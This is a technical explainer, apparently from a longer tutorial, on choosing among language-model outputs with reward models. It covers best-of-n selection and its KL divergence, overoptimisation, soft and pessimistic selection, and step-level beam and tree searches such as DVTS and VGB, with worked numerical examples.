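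Some newer methods aim to vary whole answers or steps rather than single tokens. Verbalized sampling prompts the model to write several answers, with their probabilities, in one response. Diverse Verifier Tree Search keeps the separate groups of diverse beam search but drops the token penalty. It uses a process reward model to select the steps each group keeps.

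## Picking one of many complete answers with a reward model

The usual way to choose among complete answers is best-of-n, which returns the candidate with the highest reward-model score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as a three-step algorithm:

1. Sample n answers to the prompt independently from the policy.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
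3. Return the answer with the highest score.

With n = 16 and answers of 500 tokens, the policy generates 8,000 tokens and the reward model scores 16 answers, but the user sees only one. Scoring usually takes less compute than generating, because a reward model can process a finished answer in one pass while the policy has to produce it token by token. The candidates don't depend on one another, so with enough hardware the user waits little longer than for a single answer. Huang and colleagues use n, the number of answers sampled and scored, as the measure of compute.

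Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, although developers can train a policy to imitate its choices. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which answer it selects.

### How far selection moves the output

Selection makes some answers more likely to reach the user and others less likely. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-n returns, one divides its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the policy and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

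The divergence has a simple formula if no two answers have the same score and each single answer is very unlikely. Give every answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes an answer at rank u more likely by that factor. The average logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the highest of n ranks is −1/n. The result is

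KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL formula, in nats | Chance of outscoring one ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column, n/(n + 1), is the win rate measured by the reward model's own scores. Going from 16 to 64 candidates takes four times the compute but adds only 1.3 nats of KL divergence. Picking the best of n candidates can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was.

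Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is less than double its original probability of one half. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

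The gap arises because samples can repeat, and a second copy of an answer gives the reward model nothing new to choose. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula is nearly exact for long answers but can be far too high for one-word answers.

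### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

Suppose someone asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. The right answer is 2 hours 15 minutes. An invented policy gives four kinds of answer:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Reward-model score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 15 min, no working | 49% | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 h 15 min, with working | 20% | 1.9 | Yes |
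| 2 h 55 min, no working | 30% | −0.5 | No |
| 2 h 25 min, with neat working and a confident "check" | 1% | 2.6 | No |

The reward model ranks the first three answers sensibly. Its serious mistake is on an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time, so a test on typical answers would rarely reveal it. But best-of-n returns that answer whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

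| n | Convincing wrong answer returned | Correct answer returned | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 4% | 95% | 1.49 |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | 1.98 |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | 2.23 |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | 2.55 |

The first few extra candidates help because they almost eliminate the careless answer of 2 hours 55 minutes. After that, more candidates mainly raise the chance that the reward model picks a wrong answer it scores too highly. This is called overoptimisation. A developer who watched only the last column would miss it, because that column improves steadily.

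### The 2022 measurements and later work

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold score. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They used best-of-n to select answers by proxy score and checked the gold score to see whether the answers had improved.

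The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain over a single sample fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

with α and β depending on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. Four times as many candidates would reduce the gain by only about 3%, because the divergence grows so slowly with n. These are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt such as the train question can go wrong much faster.

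Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence.

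The two terms correspond to two kinds of error. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality 1 point above average. Selection then raises true quality by half as much as it raises the score, on average, but more selection doesn't make the answers worse. True quality falls with more selection only if the errors grow as the selected answers become more unusual. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better might keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

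The gold model stood in for people, and the experiment couldn't capture cases where human labels miss what people want. The models are also long out of date, but the pattern has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the related curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality.

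Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much the amount of comparison data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence in nats. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Information about any other answers would have to come from another source.

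They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and found the n with the highest average gold score. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage. Either way, the returns to data diminish fast. Under the √log M rule, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by about 40%.

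The rule also suggests a limit on how hard to select, because the data don't support divergence beyond about log M. A developer with few comparisons should therefore use a smaller n. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences, and their theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, so developers shouldn't use its exact constants as settings for a real system.

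### Softer selection

Best-of-n always picks the candidate with the top score, however small its lead. Soft best-of-n instead draws one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the selection temperature. This is the softmax from token sampling, applied to whole answers. As T approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-n. At a very high T, the scores have almost no effect, and the method is nearly the same as taking a single sample from the policy.

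If the candidates are the four train answers, one of each, and T = 1, soft best-of-n returns the convincing wrong answer 59% of the time and a correct one 39% of the time. Best-of-n would always return the wrong one. But soft best-of-n sometimes passes over the best answer even when the reward model ranks it first. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, conclude from theory and experiments that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

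*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) models this trade-off with a setup simple enough to solve analytically. The policy is a regression that produces numerical answers with some random spread. The judge scores each answer by its squared distance from the judge's own target, which may differ from the truth. Soft selection then picks one of k answers.

Suppose the truth is 10.0 and the policy's answers average 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. One sample has an expected squared error of 0.04. If the judge's target is 10.5, picking the top-scoring answer from a huge number of samples gives an answer close to 10.5 and a squared error of about 0.25, which is much worse than no selection. If the target is 10.1, the squared error approaches 0.01 and selection is worthwhile.

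In the full model, the error falls steadily as the number of samples k grows if the judge is close enough to the truth. With a worse judge, the error is lowest at some finite k. Lowering the selection temperature T makes the method less tolerant of a bad judge, so for a given k there can also be a best T, which is lower for a better judge. With a perfect judge and T = 0, the error falls as 1/k², because the nearest of k samples is roughly 1/k from the truth.

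Halder and Pehlevan then used small language models to sample answers to GSM8K's school maths problems and other models to score the answers. They again found a best number of samples and a best selection temperature. In the theory, the advantage of extra samples shrinks as tasks get harder.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues study how close any selection method can get to a good comparison policy when it can only sample answers from a policy and score them with an imperfect reward model. This depends on the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's own answers, ε², and on coverage, C, which measures how rarely the policy produces what the comparison policy would. If the comparison policy always gives one particular answer, and the policy gives it once in 50 samples, C is 50.

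With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on best-of-n's shortfall in expected true reward is

C/n + ε√n

The first term falls with n because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because the reward model's errors can be concentrated in rare answers. A mean squared error of ε² allows an error as large as ε√n on 1/n of the policy's answers, and a set of n candidates has about a 63% chance of including one of those. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the terms are as follows:

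| n | C/n | ε√n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The best choice here is about 100 candidates, which gives a bound on the order of 0.1. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(Cε²), which is 0.03 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't always close this gap, even with the best n. It needs enough candidates to find good answers but few enough to avoid the reward model's mistakes, and one value of n can't always do both.

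Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting for caution, called b here. It works like this:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the average of max(0, score − λ)/b over these answers is exactly 1.
3. Sample fresh answers one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, score − λ)/b. Return the first accepted answer, or an extra unfiltered sample if N attempts all fail.

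If four equally likely answers have scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, setting b = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.4. The method then never accepts the first two answers, and it returns the third 25% of the time and the fourth 75% of the time. With b = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0 and the probabilities become 0%, 20%, 30% and 50%, so a larger b makes the method favor high-scoring answers less strongly.

Best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as likely. In the pessimistic method, b limits this factor, however many samples the developer draws. When b = 0.2 in the example, the top answer's probability rises from 25% to 75% and can't go higher. Huang and colleagues prove that the method reaches the √(Cε²) limit up to a constant if b is set well, and that its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

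They also compared the methods on GSM8K with an open reward model called OASST. As n increased, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and then stayed roughly level. This is good evidence that the pessimistic method protects against choosing too large an n, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned best-of-n. The pessimistic method also has a setting, b, that needs tuning.

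### Whether best-of-n is suboptimal

Adam Block, a co-author of Huang and colleagues' paper, comes to a different conclusion in a later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also say that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly either performed better than the pessimistic method or used less compute.

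The two proofs are compatible because they define success differently. Huang and colleagues use expected true reward, while Sriraman and Block use the win rate, which is how often the returned answer is better than an ordinary one from the policy.

Suppose every ordinary answer has a quality of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a selection method returns an answer of quality 0.6 four times out of five and an answer of quality 0 the rest of the time. The method wins against ordinary answers 80% of the time, but its average quality is 0.48, so its expected reward is lower than without selection. A win rate doesn't measure how badly an answer loses, and the proof against best-of-n depends on rare answers with large errors.

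The papers also measure the reward model's error differently. Sriraman and Block use pairwise error, which is how often the model puts two of the policy's answers in the wrong order. Doubling every score changes neither this error nor best-of-n's choices, but it can greatly increase the mean squared error. They argue that pairwise error is more natural because developers train reward models on comparisons and never observe a true numerical reward.

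Their case for win rate is strong when developers judge chat systems by preference tests. Expected reward seems the better measure when one bad answer can do far more harm than several slightly better ones do good. The choice of measure matters much less when answers are simply right or wrong, because expected reward and win rate then largely coincide. Both papers also find best-of-n close to optimal with the right n.

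Both papers also show that too large an n hurts. Halder and Pehlevan find that more samples can keep helping with an imperfect judge because they also make a different assumption about its errors. Their judge's error is a smooth shift in its target, whereas the lower bounds in the other two papers are for errors placed wherever they do the most damage.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler safeguard than the pessimistic method. Their method samples N answers, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 256 and M = 16, it picks from the top 16. With M fixed, increasing N only makes the estimate of the top sixteenth more accurate, so the guarantee doesn't decay. They show that the pessimistic method can do far worse than theirs on win rate, though they still expect developers to prefer plain best-of-n when they can tune n.

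### What this means for diverse candidates

More varied sampling can produce more of the correct answers that the policy rarely gives, but also more of the wrong answers that the reward model overrates. In an invented example, a narrow sampling setting answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time and gives a convincing wrong answer 0.1% of the time. A wider setting raises these rates to 6% and 1%. The reward model ranks the convincing wrong answer first, correct answers second and everything else below.

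| Setting | n | At least one correct candidate | Best-of-n returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 28% | 27% |
| Wide | 16 | 63% | 54% |
| Narrow | 256 | 99% | 77% |
| Wide | 256 | Nearly 100% | 8% |

The wide setting doubles the accuracy with 16 candidates but performs very badly with 256, even though almost every set of 256 contains a correct answer. Pass@k (third column) can only rise as the set grows, so a decoding method that improves it may still make the selected answers worse. Picking at random from the top 16 of the 256 wide samples would return a correct answer about four times in five, because on average only two or three of those 16 are convincing wrong answers.

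Too little variety also causes problems for the reward model. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had small models choose among 16 answers from a single policy. They note that this is harder than ranking answers from different models because the candidates are so similar. Pan and colleagues add that minor rewording can change reward scores substantially. Among near-copies, the highest score may therefore reflect wording rather than quality.

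The theory is less useful as a guide once the decoding method changes. Both Huang et al. and Sriraman & Block measure the reward model's error on samples from the policy. A higher temperature produces more answers that were rare in those samples, and the reward model's error on these answers may be much larger. The divergence formula also assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply directly to candidates from a beam. It also leaves out any shift that the new temperature causes before selection. A developer who changes the decoding method should therefore choose n again, using prompts with answers of known true quality.

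## Searching step by step with a reward model

Best-of-n scores an answer only when it is complete. If a ten-line solution goes wrong in the second line, the policy still writes the other eight. A process reward model scores partial answers, so a search can drop a bad attempt early and use the computation for a better one.

### Beam search over steps

*Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a December 2024 Hugging Face blog post by Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush, describes the usual method. The method has two settings. N is the number of partial answers the search generates in each round, and M is the number of ways it extends each one it keeps.

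1. Sample N first steps from the policy. A step usually ends at a line break.
2. Score each one with the process reward model and keep the N/M with the highest scores.
3. Sample M next steps for each partial answer that is left, which makes N longer partial answers.
4. Repeat the scoring and the sampling until the answers are complete or reach a length limit.
5. Rank the complete answers with the reward model and return the best.

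With N = 16 and M = 4, each round produces 16 steps, keeps the best 4 partial answers and extends each in 4 ways. The policy writes about as much text as it would for 16 separate answers, but many of the results share a beginning. If M = 1, the search never discards anything and is the same as best-of-n. If M = N, it keeps only one partial answer in each round, so all later steps build on that choice.

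Ordinary beam search lists the most probable next tokens. A proof has too many possible next lines to list, so step-by-step search samples them from the policy, with a temperature that affects how much they differ. It then uses the reward model's scores to choose which steps to keep.

### What the score of a partial answer should predict

The most useful score for a search is the value of a partial answer, which is the average reward of the complete answers the policy would write from that point. When answers are either right or wrong, the value is the share of continuations that reach the correct result.

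Many process reward models instead predict whether each step is correct, and a search guided by them may keep extending correct steps that don't lead to a solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested both kinds.

The value of a partial answer also depends on which policy finishes it. A clever opening may have a low value for a weak policy that can't complete the argument and a high value for a stronger one. A reward model trained on one policy's continuations may therefore give inaccurate scores in a search that uses a different policy.

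### Scoring single tokens

Reward-guided decoding and controlled decoding can apply the same idea to every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) describes a basic version that multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the value of the partial answer it would create. It then rescales the products to add up to 1 and uses them as the probabilities for sampling the next token.

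Take "The soup was" again, and suppose that the finished sentence should be a complaint. The values here are invented.

| Next token | Policy's probability | Value (chance of a complaint) | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.134 | 0.35 |
| cold | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.44 |
| salty | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.21 |

If the values are exact, this produces the same mix of sentences as writing many complete ones and throwing away those that aren't complaints. It can also take far less computation. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the policy samples each token from a, b and c with equal probability, and an answer is acceptable only if it contains no c. Only about one in 3,300 random 20-token answers passes. Guidance with exact values rules out c at every position, so every answer passes.

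Small errors in the values can add up over a long answer. Suppose the value model overstates the value by 10% whenever the latest token is *a*, and is otherwise correct. The guided policy then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice over 20 tokens, but over 10,000 tokens it raises the average number of *a*'s from 5,000 to 5,238. That is a shift of nearly five standard deviations, so the distribution of guided answers barely overlaps with the intended one. The answers still contain no *c*, so in this example the error harms their variety but not their correctness.

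A value model's score can also lag behind the text. In a second example, it reflects every token except the newest one, so all the possible next tokens get the same score. The guidance then has no effect, even though the score would reflect each mistake one token later.

Scoring whole steps rather than single tokens gives the search fewer chances to choose wrongly, perhaps ten for a school maths solution of several hundred tokens. Each decision is also based on more text. However, the search can choose only among the steps it samples.

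### The Hugging Face experiments

The Hugging Face team tested step-level search on the competition-style problems of MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model by 2024 standards. They sampled at temperature 0.8. At temperature 1, the model sometimes switched to Chinese characters mid-solution. They used budgets of 1 to 256 generations per problem and repeated the runs with five random seeds.

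All the methods used the same process reward model. Each partial or complete solution took the score of its latest step, because this worked better than other ways of combining the step scores. Beam search with N = 4 was as accurate as best-of-n with 16 candidates, and with N = 16 it matched best-of-n with 256. At N = 32, the small model matched Llama 3.1 8B, a model eight times its size. These budgets count generations and leave out the compute used to run the reward model.

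Averaging the results hid beam search's weakness on easier problems. The team sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, and beam search did better than best-of-n on the three harder levels. On the easier problems, particularly with large budgets, it often did worse than best-of-n and even than a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer.

The search trees suggested why. When one step received a very high score, its continuations filled the beam, and the search ended with many versions of a single attempt. On an easy problem, most independent attempts are right anyway, so narrowing the search to one of them can improve the result only slightly and can make it much worse if that attempt is wrong.

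### Diverse Verifier Tree Search

The team's remedy was Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), which divides the search into N/M independent subtrees and compares steps only within the same subtree. In each subtree, DVTS samples M steps, keeps the one with the highest score, samples M continuations of it, and so on.

Suppose the question is how many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7. With N = 8 and M = 4, there are two subtrees of four steps each. The scores are invented.

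| Subtree | First step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the numbers without a 7 and subtract from 900 | 0.92 |
| 1 | From the 900 numbers, take away those without a 7 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Add up the numbers with a 7 in each position | 0.45 |
| 1 | There are 1,000 three-digit numbers | 0.10 |
| 2 | Count the numbers with exactly one, two and three 7s | 0.81 |
| 2 | Start with the numbers from 700 to 799 | 0.70 |
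| 2 | Add up the numbers with a 7 in each position | 0.44 |
| 2 | Every tenth number contains a 7 | 0.12 |

Beam search keeps the two highest-scoring steps overall, which here are the same plan in different words. DVTS keeps the best step from each of the two subtrees, so it has two different plans.

Suppose the reward model overrates a mistake in the next step, "9 × 9 × 9 = 729 numbers have no 7". The first digit can't be 0, so the right count is 8 × 9 × 9 = 648. In beam search, this mistake can fill both places and lead to the answer 171. In DVTS, it can fill only the first place, so the second subtree can still count 225 numbers with one 7, 26 with two and 1 with three, and reach the correct total of 252.

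The reward model still has to score 252 above 171 at the end. The two subtrees can also contain the same plan, because each is expanded independently, without comparing its steps to the other's.

In the Hugging Face tests, beam search did better than DVTS at small N but worse at large N, where DVTS's advantage was mostly on easy and medium problems. When the team chose the best method for each level of difficulty, a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than a 70-billion-parameter one. Choosing this way requires an estimate of how hard each problem is. In the DeepMind study the team followed, that estimate took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest search budget.

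### When the search discards every good path

Yu and colleagues studied the effect of making the search larger. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and a beam search that kept b partial answers and extended each in eight ways. They compared it with b independent samples and measured coverage, also called pass@k.

Search had much higher coverage than independent sampling with one complete answer, but lower coverage in every setting with 32 answers. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five levels of the MATH benchmark.

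| Difficulty | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | Step-correctness model, 1 answer | Step-correctness model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The search also had the advantage of more computation. To end with 32 answers, it generated 256 candidate steps in each round, about eight times as much text as 32 independent samples.

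These results seem to contradict Hugging Face's, in which beam search helped most on hard problems. Much of the difference probably comes from how success was measured. Coverage counts a problem as solved if one of the 32 answers is correct, even if nobody could pick it out. Hugging Face measured the accuracy of the single answer that the reward model chose, and a small set of good candidates may be easier to choose from than a large mixed one. Coverage is the fairer test when a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, but it overstates the advantage of independent sampling when a reward model has to make the final choice.

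Yu and colleagues also traced where the searches failed. They called a partial answer valid if at least one of 4 sampled continuations for school maths, or 16 for MATH, reached the correct result. Between 77% and 89% of the failures happened because the search had valid partial answers at some step but kept none of them. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a continuation can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

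The researchers sampled which partial answers to keep from a softmax over the value model's scores, rather than always keeping the highest-scoring ones. At a selection temperature of 10, sampling kept at least one valid path more often, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on problems harder than those in training. If the scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate at most 11% more likely to be picked than the worst, so the choice was almost random.

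This may happen because the eight highest-scoring candidates are versions of the same idea and fail together, while eight random picks will usually include several ideas. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues found a related tendency in process reward models, which preferred responses with similar underlying patterns. However, Yu and colleagues measured the benefit at single selection steps, and random choices also keep many bad partial answers, so the final answers may not improve as much.

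### Tests outside school maths

Scoring steps is harder in law because several lines of argument can be reasonable. Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, compared DVTS, best-of-n and majority voting on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions, with at most 16 generations per question.

With a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, DVTS improved on majority voting by only 4% for a 3-billion-parameter policy and 2% for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and made no real difference for a 70-billion-parameter policy. Best-of-n with a large reward model trained on legal data did slightly better than DVTS at all three policy sizes, so the training data may matter more than the search.

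The exception was a set of questions with 32 options each. With the largest policy, DVTS improved on majority voting by 12.4%, and best-of-n improved on it by 10.2%. These are relative gains, and accuracy on this test was only about 20%, so 12.4% amounts to roughly two percentage points. On the other four tests, the same policy gained almost nothing from either method or did worse.

Romano and colleagues also varied the number of subtrees while keeping N at 16. On bar exam questions, accuracy was 55.6% with two subtrees, 59.5% with four and 61.8% with eight. More subtrees add variety but also leave the reward model fewer options at each step, so either change could explain the gain. On the 32-option questions, going from four subtrees to eight helped with two reward models and hurt with a third.

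Reasoning models raise a different problem. Their working can run to many thousands of tokens, with false starts and corrections, and it has no obvious steps to label. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore trained a value model on random cut-off points. For each of about 45,000 maths problems, they:

- generated 14 solutions with models of four sizes
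- cut each solution at four random places
- had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish the answer from each cut
- recorded whether the result was correct, wrong or unfinished

After filtering, this gave 2.5 million examples. The search used blocks of 4,096 tokens, two continuations per partial answer, and separate subtrees for the larger budgets. Finally, it added up the scores of answers with the same final result and returned the result with the highest total.

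The researchers tested it on 120 problems from four high school competitions. These are the average accuracies for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with 256 generations, in per cent:

| Scoring model | Weighted vote, no search | Weighted vote after search |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 39.7 | – |
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
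| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |

More than half of the 6-point gain over plain voting came from using the value model to weight the votes. The search added 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120. With the two older process reward models, the search added 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Good scores seem to help more than search does, and search is hardly worth running when the scores are poor.

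The benefit also varied with the policy. Search with the same value model raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 50.5% with plain voting to 56.4%, but a 14-billion-parameter policy's only from 59.6% to 61.0%, with smaller budgets. On the 2025 edition of one competition, the larger policy scored lower with the search (59.6%) than with a plain vote (67.0%). This may be partly because the value model had learned from a much weaker model's attempts to finish each solution.

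### A beam search that fails with perfect scores

Better scores would fix many of these failures, but Rohatgi and colleagues constructed an example in which beam search fails even when every value is exact. Suppose an answer is a string of 20 binary digits, and the policy picks each digit at random. The rewards are as follows:

- An answer that starts with 1 earns 1/512, whatever comes next.
- An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

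The best answers start with 0. But if the policy continues at random, ten zeros in a row come up once in 1,024 attempts, so during the first ten digits any partial answer that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, while any that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512. After ten digits, all 512 partial answers that start with 1 rank above all those that start with 0. A beam with 512 places or fewer therefore keeps only answers that start with 1 and ends up with a reward of 1/512.

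For an answer of H digits, the beam must hold more than 2^(H/2 − 1) candidates, which means more than 512 for 20 digits and more than 524,288 for 40. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability times reward does much better, returning a perfect answer a third of the time.

The values fail here because they are averages over random continuations, and the search doesn't continue at random. If it had kept a partial answer that starts with 0, the values would have led it to choose zeros in the second half. Scoring partial answers by the best reachable reward instead of the average would let even a beam that keeps only one partial answer succeed. But developers usually estimate scores from sampled continuations, which show the average and may never include the best case.

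The example also depends on rewards between 0 and 1. If every answer is either right or wrong, the value of a partial answer is the average of the values of its extensions, so at least one extension is as good as the average. A search that examines every next token and always takes the one with the highest value will then reach a correct answer, if one exists and the values are exact. In maths, the larger danger is therefore wrong scores, or good steps that the search never samples. The example applies more directly to open-ended writing, where quality is a matter of degree, though nobody knows how often real tasks resemble it.

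### Going back

Beam search can't recover a partial answer once it has discarded it. Rohatgi and colleagues' alternative, VGB, can undo a step. It treats all the partial answers as a tree and moves around it at random. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise, it chooses among these moves:

- adding a next step, with a weight equal to the step's probability times the estimated value of the result
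- removing the latest step, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current partial answer

Suppose the current partial answer has an estimated value of 0.5 and there are two possible next steps. One has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a value of 0.7, and the other has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a value of 0.2. The forward weights add up to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, so when the search moves, it goes back half the time. If both steps lead to a value of 0.1 instead, the forward weights add up to 0.1, and the search goes back with a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

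The search therefore moves to an overrated partial answer too often, but it also backs out of it more often. For complete answers, the two effects cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimated value is within a constant factor of the truth, and the true reward is available for complete answers, VGB can get as close as desired to the right mix of answers. Errors in the estimates don't build up as answers get longer, and the search can now act on late scores by going back.

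The number of moves VGB needs to get a complete answer grows roughly as H³, where H is the number of steps, or as H² with a known improvement, so long answers can take much more time. Ignoring constants, H³ is 1,000 for a ten-step solution and 125 million for a 500-token answer generated one token per step. The researchers' tests were small. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and VGB's sentences scored higher for coherence than those from token-level guidance, with another language model as the judge. The improvements mostly required extra computation.

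Monte Carlo tree search, an older method, can also return to earlier branches. It chooses the branch with the highest

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's estimated value, N is the number of visits to the point where it starts, n is the number of visits to the branch itself, and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 1 and 100 visits, a branch with a value of 0.6 and 90 visits scores 0.83, while one with a value of 0.3 and 10 visits scores 0.98. The search tries the weaker branch again because it knows less about it. Chen and colleagues compared this method with beam search, best-of-n and majority voting on maths problems. They found tree search the most accurate with plenty of computation and recommended best-of-n when computation is short.

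### A guarantee for beam search and its assumptions

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a different kind of search, which ranks partial answers by the policy's own log probabilities and uses a reward model to score only the complete answers. The search has no direct access to the policy's probabilities, so it estimates them from the frequencies of next tokens sampled after each partial answer.

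With sampling, rare tokens can appear by luck and crowd out the right beginning. The risk depends on C, which is 1 divided by the probability of the right token. If that probability is 2%, C is 50. The paper proves that for some policies, ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time if it draws C²/16 samples or fewer per partial answer, which is 156 here. The proof requires far more than C⁴ possible tokens, or 6.25 million here. No ordinary vocabulary is that large, but there could be that many possible whole steps.

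The version by He and colleagues discards any token whose estimated probability falls below a threshold, so the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². With best-of-n, if the right token has a probability of 0.8 at each of 100 positions, a complete answer is right about once in 5 billion attempts. The total number of samples the filtered search needs grows only in proportion to C, the beam width and the cube of the answer's length.

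This guarantee depends on a strong assumption. At every length, the right beginning must be more probable than any other beginning by a factor of at least e^(κt), where t is the number of tokens so far and κ is a positive constant. When another beginning differs from the right one only in its last token, the probabilities of the earlier tokens cancel out, so the right token must be the most probable one at every step. Greedy decoding would therefore find the right answer without any search if the probabilities were available. The guarantee matters mainly for someone who can sample from a model but can't see its probabilities, and it doesn't cover the hard problems on which the most likely first step is wrong.

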